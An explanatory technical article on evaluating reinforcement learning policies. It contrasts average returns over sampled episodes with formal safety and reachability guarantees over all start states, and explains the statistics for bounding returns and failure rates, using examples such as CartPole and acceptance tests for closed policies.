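# Evaluating reinforcement learning policies: average reward over rollouts and guarantees on all states

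## What an average return measures and what a guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the *state* of its surroundings, chooses an *action* and receives a number called the *reward*. Training adjusts how it chooses actions to make the total reward as large as possible. The result is a *policy*, a rule that maps each state to an action, usually represented by a neural network and sometimes by a decision tree. Researchers have trained policies to play games, steer robots and smooth road traffic. Before using a policy, people need to know how well it behaves. The common method is to run it many times and average the rewards. The alternative, which comes from software and circuit verification, is to prove that the policy meets a stated requirement from every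 possible starting state. A policy can have an average reward close to the maximum and still fail the requirement from some starting states.

### A pole on a cart

The ideas are easiest to see on CartPole, a control problem that goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson in 1983. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that moves along a frictionless track. In the standard version, documented in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. At each step, the policy pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns one point. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from upright, when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. A run is called an *episode* or *rollout*, and its total reward is the *return*, G. In CartPole, the return is the number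 of steps the policy lasted.

Every episode starts close to balance. The environment draws each of the four numbers uniformly at random between −0.05 and 0.05. For the angle, which is in radians, this range is just under three degrees to either side. The set of possible starts, [−0.05, 0.05]⁴, is the *start set* S₀, and the distribution of the draw is the *start distribution* μ.

The formal model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on anything before the current state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds a reward function and a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric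 MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) leaves out the reward, because its goal is proofs rather than scores, and adds a set of initial states. In CartPole, P involves no chance because the laws of motion fix the next state, s′ = f(s, a). Once the start state is drawn, the policy determines the whole episode.

### The two questions

An evaluator who wants the average estimates the *expected return*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu}\,[\,G\,]$$

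An evaluator who wants a guarantee tries to establish a statement of the form that König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, use for decision-tree policies:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \le n : \; s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}$$

The guarantee means that, from every start state, the state stays in the safe set at every step up to n, the *horizon*. For CartPole, König and colleagues take the safe set to be the states inside the limits of 12 degrees and 2.4 units, with n = 200.

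The expected return averages the returns from all start states, weighted by each state's probability. So if the policy fails immediately from a region of probability q, the expected return drops by at most 500q. The guarantee is false if the policy leaves the safe set from even one start state, however improbable.

König and colleagues sampled 10⁸ start states for a CartPole decision tree with a near-maximal average return, and the tree left the safe set before step 200 from 12 of them. A guarantee that the tree stays safe for 200 steps from every start state is therefore false. Yet even if those 12 episodes had scored zero, they would have lowered the average by only 0.00006 points out of 500, and an evaluator who ran 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in 8,000 of seeing such a failure. The tree was one of six with near-maximal averages, and the verifier could not prove any of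 them safe for 200 steps. CartPole is also a favorable case for the average, because it gives reward only for staying inside the limits.

Even a perfect average return does not guarantee success from every start. If the expected return is exactly 500, the failing starts together have probability zero, but they can still exist in a continuous start set, for example as a single point or a thin surface. A policy can also satisfy the guarantee with a low average return. If it kept the pole up for 200 steps from every start and then always dropped it, it would satisfy the guarantee with an average of about 200.

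Some work on safe reinforcement learning attaches a separate cost to dangerous behaviour and requires the expected total cost, which is still an average, to stay under a limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this definition and explicitly warns that a single run may exceed the limit, and that experimenters can only estimate the expectation from finitely many episodes. An average is good enough if good episodes can make up for a bad one, as they can in a video game but mostly cannot for a robot that works next to people.

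### Staying safe and reaching a goal

A *property* is a yes-or-no requirement on behaviour, and most of those that researchers try to prove come in two kinds. The CartPole statement is an *invariance* property: the state must stay in a safe set. A *reachability* property requires the policy to get somewhere in time:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \exists t \le n : \; s_t \in S_{\text{goal}}$$

The usual example is MountainCar, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to drive back and forth in a valley until it has enough energy. In the continuous version that König and colleagues use, the car starts at rest between positions −0.6 and −0.4 and must reach at least 0.45 within 200 steps.

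Temporal logic, the usual notation for such requirements, has an operator for each kind, "always" and "eventually". In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) show how to nest these operators to express longer instructions, such as visiting two offices repeatedly while never entering a conference room that is in use. Many robot tasks need only a simple combination of the two, called *reach-avoid*, in which the robot must reach the goal without entering an unsafe state on the way.

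The negation of a safety property is a reachability property, and vice versa. An episode that never enters a set X stays in the complement of X, and Mallik and Žikelić use this to turn the negation of a reachability property into a safety property. In practice, the two kinds differ in when a failure becomes visible. A fallen pole is visible on the step at which it falls, but a car that will miss its goal looks like any other car until step n, even though the mistake may lie near the beginning of the episode.

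### Which states "all states" covers

Taken literally, "safe in all states" covers every point of the state space, and hardly any control policy could satisfy it. Gymnasium puts no bound on CartPole's velocities, so the state space includes states where the pole is at 11.9 degrees and falling so fast that no push can keep it within 12 degrees. It also includes states that no running episode visits, because the observation range extends to twice the limits at which an episode ends.

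Claims about every point in a region make sense for a single decision. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the policy must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within some margin of that situation. Proving this requires only the policy, not a model of what happens next. It also proves less, because a policy that passes such a test at every step may still end up in danger as small errors build up over a long run.

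For a whole episode, "all states" normally means every state in the start set S₀. Even a small start set contains infinitely many points, so no list of test runs can cover it. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) searches for the best small decision tree on up to 100 randomly drawn start states. The method guarantees that no tree in the search space does better on those starts, but the guarantee does not cover any others. The choice of S₀ is also the first thing to check in a proof. According to König and colleagues, related proofs for MountainCar begin from only 15 to 30 percent of the start positions the environment allows.

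From the start set the policy moves on to further states. With Sᵢ for the states it can be in after i steps,

$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) : s \in S_i \,\}$$

and together these sets hold every state *reachable* from S₀. The CartPole guarantee amounts to the claim that S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ all lie inside the safe set. It therefore covers a great many states that are not start states, and leaves out all those that the policy never gets into. A different policy has different reachable sets, so retraining makes the old proof void.

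Some methods compute the set of states that a guarantee covers instead of taking it as given. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) computed a *region of attraction* for a decision tree policy for CartPole, which is a set of states around the balanced position from which the system provably returns to balance.

### When the environment is random

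Real machines don't always carry out actions as commanded. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model this in CartPole with "sticky" actions, where the cart carries out the chosen push twice with probability 0.2. The same policy can then produce different episodes from the same start, so we have to specify which of them a guarantee covers.

The strict version of the guarantee covers every outcome the model allows. In Bacci and Parker's experiments, which run for seven steps, each push can either stick or not, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns from each start state. The policy has to avoid failure in all of them, including the one in which every push sticks, which has a probability of about one in 78,000. If a disturbance can take any value, as one drawn from a bell curve can, few policies would meet this standard.

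The probabilistic version puts a proven bound on the chance of a violation. Let p_k(s) be the probability that the policy reaches a failure state within k steps from s. It is 1 if s is itself a failure state, 0 if s is not and k = 0, and otherwise

$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \; p_{k-1}(s')$$

A computer can calculate p_k directly for one start state if each step has only a few possible outcomes. But there are infinitely many start states, so Bacci and Parker prove upper bounds on p_k for whole regions at once. Later methods don't need the step limit. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) describes a robot in a warehouse with slippery floors. A proof shows that from anywhere near the centre of one room, the robot has a probability of at least 0.88 of reaching the centre of the next without hitting a wall.

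The bound of 0.88 holds for every start state, including the worst; only the slipping is random. A policy's *failure probability*, by contrast, is the chance of a violation when the start state is also drawn from a distribution. It can be tiny even when a policy always fails from particular start states, as with the twelve CartPole starts.

*Almost-sure* satisfaction lies between the strict and the probabilistic version. It requires the property to hold with probability one, so violating outcomes may exist, but their total probability is zero. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that reinforcement learning methods typically don't formally guarantee even this, except possibly when there are finitely many states and actions.

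The probability in a guarantee can also be over the randomness of training. Under the safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, expected cost is within a limit with high probability over that randomness. The meaning of "safe with probability 0.99" therefore depends on what the probability is over.

### A policy in the form of a tree

A *decision-tree policy* picks its action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. It starts at the top node, compares one state variable with a threshold, moves to the left or right child according to the answer, and repeats this until it arrives at a leaf, which holds an action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a tree for CartPole with three tests and four leaves. The top node asks which way the pole is turning, and the node on either side asks which way it leans.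 With letters for the thresholds and positive numbers for "right", the tree comes to this:

| Angular velocity ω | Angle θ | Position x, velocity v | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω ≤ c | θ ≤ a | any | push left |
| ω ≤ c | θ > a | any | push right |
| ω > c | θ ≤ b | any | push left |
| ω > c | θ > b | any | push right |

The two lower tests are almost the same, and the tree uses the angular velocity only to choose between a and b. If a equalled b, the top test would have no effect, and a single test on the angle could replace the tree. According to Vos and Verwer, four leaves are enough for a near-optimal return on CartPole.

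Each test in a tree uses one variable, so its boundary is flat and perpendicular to that variable's axis. The tests along a path from the top to a leaf together confine each variable to an interval (possibly an unbounded one), so the states that follow that path form a box. Since every state follows exactly one path, the boxes fill the state space without overlapping, and the policy takes the same action throughout each box. In a neural network, the boundary between "push left" and "push right" can slant and bend through all four dimensions, and even a small network has thousands of parameters. These differences are the main reason proofs about trees are easier.

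### What each evaluation needs

To estimate an average return, an evaluator needs the policy and a simulator that can draw a start state, accept an action, and return the next state and the reward. The simulator may be a black box, or even the physical machine if its owner can tolerate failures during the evaluation.

A proof requires the evaluator to specify more than an average return does. The evaluator must write down the property, the start set and the horizon, and supply an *environment model*, the equations or transition table that stand for the environment. Bacci and Parker also require a fault model, which gives the probability of each way an action can go wrong. According to Marzari and colleagues, any proof about whole episodes requires the evaluator to know the dynamics or be able to approximate them conservatively. This requirement rules out many environments. Bastani and colleagues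 trained a tree that played the Atari game Pong perfectly, but they had no equations for the game, so they proved their never-loses property on a toy version they had written themselves.

Their CartPole proof had similar limits. It covered the full start box, but only for the first ten steps, and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Eight years later, König and colleagues ran their own verifier on their six high-scoring trees. All six passed for ten steps, including the one that drops the pole from 12 in 10⁸ starts.

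## Measuring the average return

A short program can estimate the expected return J(π). Most errors come from running the wrong episodes or drawing conclusions that the average does not support.

### Fixing the procedure

The evaluator freezes the policy so that it stops learning, and fixes the action rule, the start distribution and the step limit. The evaluator then runs N new episodes and reports the mean return with a confidence interval.

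Many policies output a probability for each action, so the evaluator has to choose an action rule. The policy can sample from these probabilities, as it usually does in training, or always take the most probable action, which is the *greedy* rule. The two rules can have different expected returns, so they count as two policies. The greedy rule also removes a source of variation. *The Latent Bridge* (2026), a study of agents that play Atari video games, used greedy actions and ran four episodes for each of three seeds. (A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator.) Episodes with the same seed often repeated one trajectory, and many of the measured spreads were zero. Zeros that come from repeated trajectories are not evidence of reliability.

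A step limit can make a policy look better than it is. In the classic version of MountainCar, the agent loses a point on every step until the car gets out of the valley. Early experiments had no limit, and a learning agent's first episode ran for a few thousand steps on average. A later version ends each episode after 200 steps. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) ran one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits gave higher averages and less spread, because an agent whose car was stuck stopped losing points at the limit.

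"Fresh" episodes are ones the evaluator did not use to choose the policy. Training produces many saved versions of a policy, and if the evaluator picks the one with the best score and reports that score, part of the score is luck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that some researchers reported the best score seen during training and others reported the score at the end. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, this choice made more difference than the choice between the algorithms they were comparing.

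### An interval around the mean

The sample mean Ḡ differs from J(π) by chance. The textbook interval for J(π) is

$$\bar G \;\pm\; t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the N returns. For 95 percent confidence, the multiplier t is 1.96 when N is large, 2.26 for ten episodes and 4.30 for three. "95 percent" describes the method: if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain J(π).

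Suppose a CartPole policy scores 500 in 999 episodes and 100 in one. The mean is 499.6, the standard deviation is 12.6, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 498.8 to 500.4. The upper end is above 500, the highest possible return, so the bell-curve approximation behind the formula fits these data badly.

The *bootstrap* does not rely on the bell curve. The evaluator draws 1,000 returns at random from the 1,000 observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and computes their mean. The evaluator repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the interval. Each copy of the bad episode in a resample lowers that resample's mean by 0.4, and the interval is 498.8 to 500. But the bootstrap can only reuse returns that the evaluator has seen. If the policy fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, a batch of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance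 of containing no failure, in which case both methods would give an interval from 500 to 500.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any number of episodes and any shape of distribution. It requires independent episodes and known limits a and b on the return:

$$P(\bar G - J \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives a lower bound with confidence 1 − δ:

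$$J \;\ge\; \bar G - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

In the CartPole example, b − a is 500, and with δ = 0.05 the margin is 19.4 points, so the expected return is at least 480.2 with 95% confidence. This bound is much looser than the bootstrap interval, but its confidence level already accounts for batches that miss the failures. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 374,000 episodes.

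The margin in a Hoeffding bound depends on the range of possible returns, not on how much the observed returns varied. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal. It averaged 26.45 over 10,000 episodes with slightly noisy actions, and the Hoeffding lower bound was −273.54. At their confidence level, a margin of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000 points, in a task where none of the reported averages reached 30. With that range, a margin of one point would require 900 million episodes. The same margin matters little on their walking task, where the average was 2,880.78 and the lower bound was 2,580.78. An evaluator should therefore work out the tightest range that the reward function guarantees before running any episodes. GS and colleagues also wrongly describe the bound as the minimum reward the agent would receive.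 It is a bound on the expected return, and single episodes can fall far below it. They decide whether to accept or reject a policy by counting failures instead.

### What each statistic hides

The mean is one way to summarise the 1,000 CartPole returns. The *interquartile mean* is the average of the middle half of the returns. *Conditional value at risk* is the average of a chosen worst share. Here that share is the worst 1 percent, which is ten episodes, nine with a return of 500 and one with a return of 100.

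| Statistic | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 499.6 | Whether one episode went badly wrong or many fell slightly short |
| Median | 500 | Up to 499 failures, however bad |
| Interquartile mean | 500 | Up to 250 failures, however bad |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | 460 | Whether one of the ten failed badly or all ten fell moderately short |
| Minimum | 100 | How often failures happen |

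A second policy that scores 500 in 600 episodes and 499 in the other 400 also has a mean of 499.6. It kept the pole up for at least 200 steps in every episode, while the first policy dropped it at step 100 in one episode. The conditional value at risk distinguishes the two policies, since it is 460 for the first and 499 for the second.

The two statistics that reveal the failure are also the least stable, because one is computed from ten episodes and the other from a single episode. In a batch without the failure, all five statistics would be 500. Adding episodes can lower the minimum but never raise it, so comparing the minimum of 100 episodes with that of 10,000 is unfair to the policy with the longer test. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution as the share of scores above each threshold. For the first CartPole policy, this curve stays at 100 percent up to a return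 of 100, then at 99.9 percent up to 500.

### One policy or the algorithm that trained it

Running the same training algorithm again with another seed gives a different policy, sometimes a much worse one. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to an individual animal. A researcher who proposes a new training method needs to know what someone can expect from training with it again, which the spread between training runs helps to show. A buyer of a finished controller needs to know how well that one frozen policy will do, and the spread between its episodes helps to estimate this.

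With K training runs and N episodes per run, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{KN}$$

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. In one set of experiments, *PAVE* (2026), a study of robot policies, trained three policies per task and method and tested each in 100 trials. It correctly reports a sample size of three. GS and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per task but ran 10,000 episodes per test. Their averages are precise for those policies but can't show how the algorithms usually perform.

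The number of runs needed to compare two algorithms grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. To detect a true difference Δ, each algorithm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms, β the accepted rate of misses, and the z values come from the normal distribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to refining already trained models with reinforcement learning, gives figures for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. Establishing a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. According to the guide, many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

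Even a confidence interval computed over runs can miss the true mean. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, where about 5 percent of its runs go very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60 percent chance of including none of these. In their example, all ten runs went well, and four of the intervals they computed, including a t interval and a bootstrap interval, lay entirely above the true mean. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality did contain the true mean, but it was so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm with this method took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 using the bootstrap.

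They also recommend *tolerance intervals*, which estimate the range that covers a given share of trained agents, such as 90 percent. As the number of runs grows, a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width, while a tolerance interval still reflects the variation between agents. This matters when few agents perform close to the mean. Of 1,000 DQN agents trained on MountainCar, most ended near −450 and some near −250, and hardly any were close to the mean of −425.

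### Many runs on many tasks

Researchers usually test a new algorithm on a set of tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing the results with the interquartile mean. They first rescale each game's scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They then pool the scores from all runs on all games, drop the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest. Each pooled score is an average over 100 episodes played after training.

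For the interval, they use a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game so that every resample has the same number of runs per game. To test it, they trained five published algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games and drew smaller sets of runs from the results. The intervals were about right with ten runs per game and too narrow with three. The median over games, then the usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to reach acceptable uncertainty, while most researchers at the time ran three to ten. On another set of 16 games, several published improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent probability of being improvements.

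The interquartile mean works well across Atari games because some are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, and either kind can dominate a plain mean. Patterson and colleagues warn that within a single environment, it removes the runs that matter most. Some of their DQN agents flew off into space in a moon-landing game, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time, in a cliff-walking task. The interquartile mean would exclude these failures because it drops the lowest quarter of runs.

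### Comparing two policies

Comparing two policies takes fewer episodes if both face the same start states, because the variation due to start states then largely cancels out. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) ran every policy on the same 100 episodes, reserved for evaluation, and bootstrapped the per-episode differences. It explicitly makes no claim about variation between training seeds, since it had only eight.

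Another common tool in 2026 is the *sign-flip test*. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) trained each method with the same seven seeds and took the difference between two methods for each seed. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share of them that give an average difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The lowest possible p-value is 2/128, or 0.016, even if one method wins on all seven seeds. With five seeds the minimum is 0.06, so the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

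*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power grids, uses five seeds and applies the test to 50 to 250 pairs of episodes instead. But episodes with the same training seed share a policy, so a low p-value supports a claim about those trained policies, not about the algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether because these tests reduce the result to yes or no. They prefer an interval for the size of the difference.

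Evaluators can fool themselves with any test if they adjust it after seeing the results. *BAPR* (2026), a study of control in changing environments, used a written decision rule, which its five-seed pilot failed. The researchers used the pilot only to work out that they needed ten seeds, and froze the algorithm, the seeds and the rule before training new policies. The rule required, among other things, a higher return on at least eight of the ten seeds and a 95 percent interval entirely above zero.

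On real robots, the number of episodes limits how precisely the average return can be measured. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state the number of trials behind a result. The most common number was ten per condition. Even with twenty trials per condition, the usual statistical tests can't distinguish two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

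A *sequential* test saves episodes by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, checking after every episode and stopping at the first significant result produces far too many false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, avoid this with a score X that starts at 1 and works like a gambler's capital. After each pair of episodes, with returns r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the evaluator updates it:

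$$X_{n} = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr)$$

The stake ξₙ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier episodes. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check X after every pair, stop when it reaches 20, and conclude that the new policy is better, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. If the new policy were better by exactly 0.1 in every pair, X would reach 20 after 32 pairs at a stake of 1.

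Snyder and colleagues compared policies from four common training algorithms on simulated robots, allowing up to 1,000 episodes per policy. Distinguishing PPO from DDPG took 8 episodes per policy on a running task and 267 on balancing an inverted pendulum. The SAC and TD3 policies both got the maximum return in every pendulum episode, so the test never distinguished them. The six CartPole trees of König and colleagues come close to this. When average returns are at the maximum, comparing them can't show which policy fails less often.

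### An average belongs to its distribution

Intervals and tests account for random variation between episodes drawn from one distribution, but not for a change in the distribution. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 17 original Atari games and tested them on 32 modified versions, made by overwriting values in the game's memory while it ran. Most of the changes make the game easier or only alter its colours. Each agent played 30 episodes per version, ten for each of three seeds. The table gives interquartile means for two widely used algorithms, PPO and IMPALA.

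| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo | No enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout | All blocks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

About 130 volunteers each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and the modified version. Their scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study, so the agents' scores can't have dropped because the modified games were harder. The researchers explain the drop in Pong by the fact that the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. The size of the drops applies only to the agents tested, and most of their algorithms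 date from 2015 to 2020.

For PPO on the original Pong, the 95 percent interval was 14 to 19. Running more episodes of the original game would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to −15. Sensor noise can have a similar effect. GS and colleagues tested a goal-reaching policy that averaged 26.34 with noisy actions alone. The average fell to 2.01 when they also added noise of the same relative size to its observations.

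## Bounding the failure rate from sampled episodes

An evaluator who cares about failures can count them instead of averaging rewards. They choose a property in advance, such as staying within CartPole's limits for 200 steps, and mark each episode as a pass or a fail. The failure probability, p, is unknown, but because each episode has only two possible outcomes, the evaluator can calculate a bound on p that holds for any number of episodes.

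### When no episode fails

Suppose a policy passes all N episodes. If the episodes are independent, each passes with probability 1 − p, and all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The evaluator looks for the value of p at which this probability is down to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If the failure rate p were larger than p_max, N passes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the evaluator can state with 95 percent confidence that p is at most p_max. Taking logarithms of (1 − p_max)^N = 0.05 gives N ln(1 − p_max) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p_max is small, ln(1 − p_max) is close to −p_max, so p_max ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

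| Episodes, all passed | Upper bound on p | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

A robot hand with a perfect record over ten trials, the usual number in Abuelsamen's survey, may therefore still fail one time in four.

Published bounds can differ slightly from those given by this formula. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give a lower bound of 83.2 percent on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, where the formula gives 86.1 percent. Their figure matches a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula.

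The bound shrinks only as 1/N. At one minute per episode, 300 million episodes on a robot would take 570 years. A fast simulator can run episodes on this scale for a toy problem, and König and colleagues simulated 100 million CartPole episodes. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous episodes more often and corrects for the oversampling, can reduce the number of episodes needed.

### When some episodes fail

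Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. If k of N episodes fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} = \delta$$

With k = 0 and δ = 0.05, this is the equation for a perfect record. For other values of k, the solution is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which can be computed with a statistics library.

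For the CartPole policy that dropped the pole in one of 1,000 episodes, the equation becomes (1 − p)^1000 + 1000p(1 − p)^999 = 0.05, which gives an upper bound of p = 0.47 percent. The observed failure rate is 0.1 percent, so the true rate could be almost five times as high. For large N, the bound is about 3/N with no failures, 4.7/N with one and 6.3/N with two.

The textbook alternative is the Wald interval, which puts a margin of z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N) around the observed rate p̂. Like the standard interval for the mean return, it has zero width when nothing fails. If p is 1 percent, this happens in 61 percent of batches of 50 episodes, so a nominal 90 percent interval misses p more often than it contains it.

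Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, call a method *sound* if it reaches its stated confidence for every value of the true probability p. The Wald interval and several popular refinements of it are unsound. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is sound and needs at most 9,701 episodes to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to pass/fail outcomes, needs 18,445.

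### An acceptance test for closed policies

GS and colleagues built an acceptance test based on the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is meant for a buyer, such as a telecom operator, whose vendor delivers a policy as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer can send states to the policy and receive actions, but can't see the network or the reward used in training.

An episode fails if the policy does not complete the task or if the episode's total safety cost exceeds a limit, here 100. Both conditions are needed because a policy could avoid breaking any safety rule by ending every episode immediately, or always finish the task by ignoring the rules. The buyer runs 10,000 episodes and accepts the policy if the resulting upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5 percent.

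GS and colleagues tried the test on policies from four training algorithms in three simulated robot tasks. PPO and TRPO maximise reward alone. Their "Lagrangian" versions also penalise safety cost and adjust the penalty during training to keep the average cost under a limit. The table gives the results for TRPO and its Lagrangian version without added noise.

| Task | Policy | Missed task | Over safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
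|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO | 0.00% | 12.28% | 12.28% | 13.05% | Fail |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
| SafetyCar | TRPO | 0.00% | 19.70% | 19.70% | 20.63% | Fail |
| SafetyCar | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |

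On SafetyAnt, a buyer who checked only the task would have accepted the TRPO policy, which exceeded the safety budget in nearly every episode. On SafetyPointGoal, the PPO-Lagrangian policy would pass a safety-only test, with an upper bound of 2.37 percent, but it missed the goal in 5.8 percent of episodes. All six PPO and PPO-Lagrangian policies failed the combined test.

The bounds also account for the number of noise settings. GS and colleagues tested each policy under three levels of sensor noise combined with three levels of action noise. If each of the nine bounds had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong bound would be 61 percent. They therefore used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each bound is allowed an error of δ = 0.1/9, or about 1.1 percent, so all nine hold together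 with at least 90 percent confidence. The correction adds little to the bound when failures are rare. For 10,000 episodes without a failure, it raises the bound from 0.023 to 0.045 percent. The correction covers only one policy and one type of noise at a time, so the 90 percent does not apply to the whole set of published verdicts.

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy was rejected on SafetyCar only because of the correction. It failed in 4.60 percent of episodes, and without the correction its upper bound would have been about 4.9 percent, low enough to pass. The 10,000 episodes were too few to rule out a failure probability above 5 percent at the required confidence, but the true probability may still be lower. In a test planned for 20,000 episodes, the policy would have passed with the same observed failure rate.

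The safety budget affects the bound much more than the statistics do. Training with the Lagrangian algorithms used an average cost limit of 25, a quarter of the test budget. GS and colleagues recalculated the TRPO-Lagrangian bounds on SafetyAnt for other budgets, under small bounded disturbances and averaged over the nine settings. The average bound was 3.2 percent with a budget of 100, 37.6 percent with 50 and 79.5 percent with 25. A buyer has to set the budget before seeing any results, based on what the machine can tolerate.

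Noise also affected whether a policy passed. On SafetyPointGoal, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy tolerated random action noise, but sensor noise at 5 percent of each sensor's range raised its failure rate from 2.87 to 38.89 percent. GS and colleagues define a policy's safe *operational design domain* as the settings in which it passes. They draw this domain as a continuous region, but their bounds hold only at the nine settings they tested. A policy that passes with no sensor noise and fails at 5 percent could start to fail at any level in between.

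### What can invalidate the bound

The formula is valid only if the episodes are independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each episode and draw a new start state and new noise. If seeds are reused and 1,000 passes contain only 20 different episodes, each repeated 50 times, the upper bound is 13.9 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Trials on a real robot can be dependent because they share a calibration or the same day's lighting. An evaluator also cannot get a larger N by counting steps instead of episodes, because each step continues from the one before.

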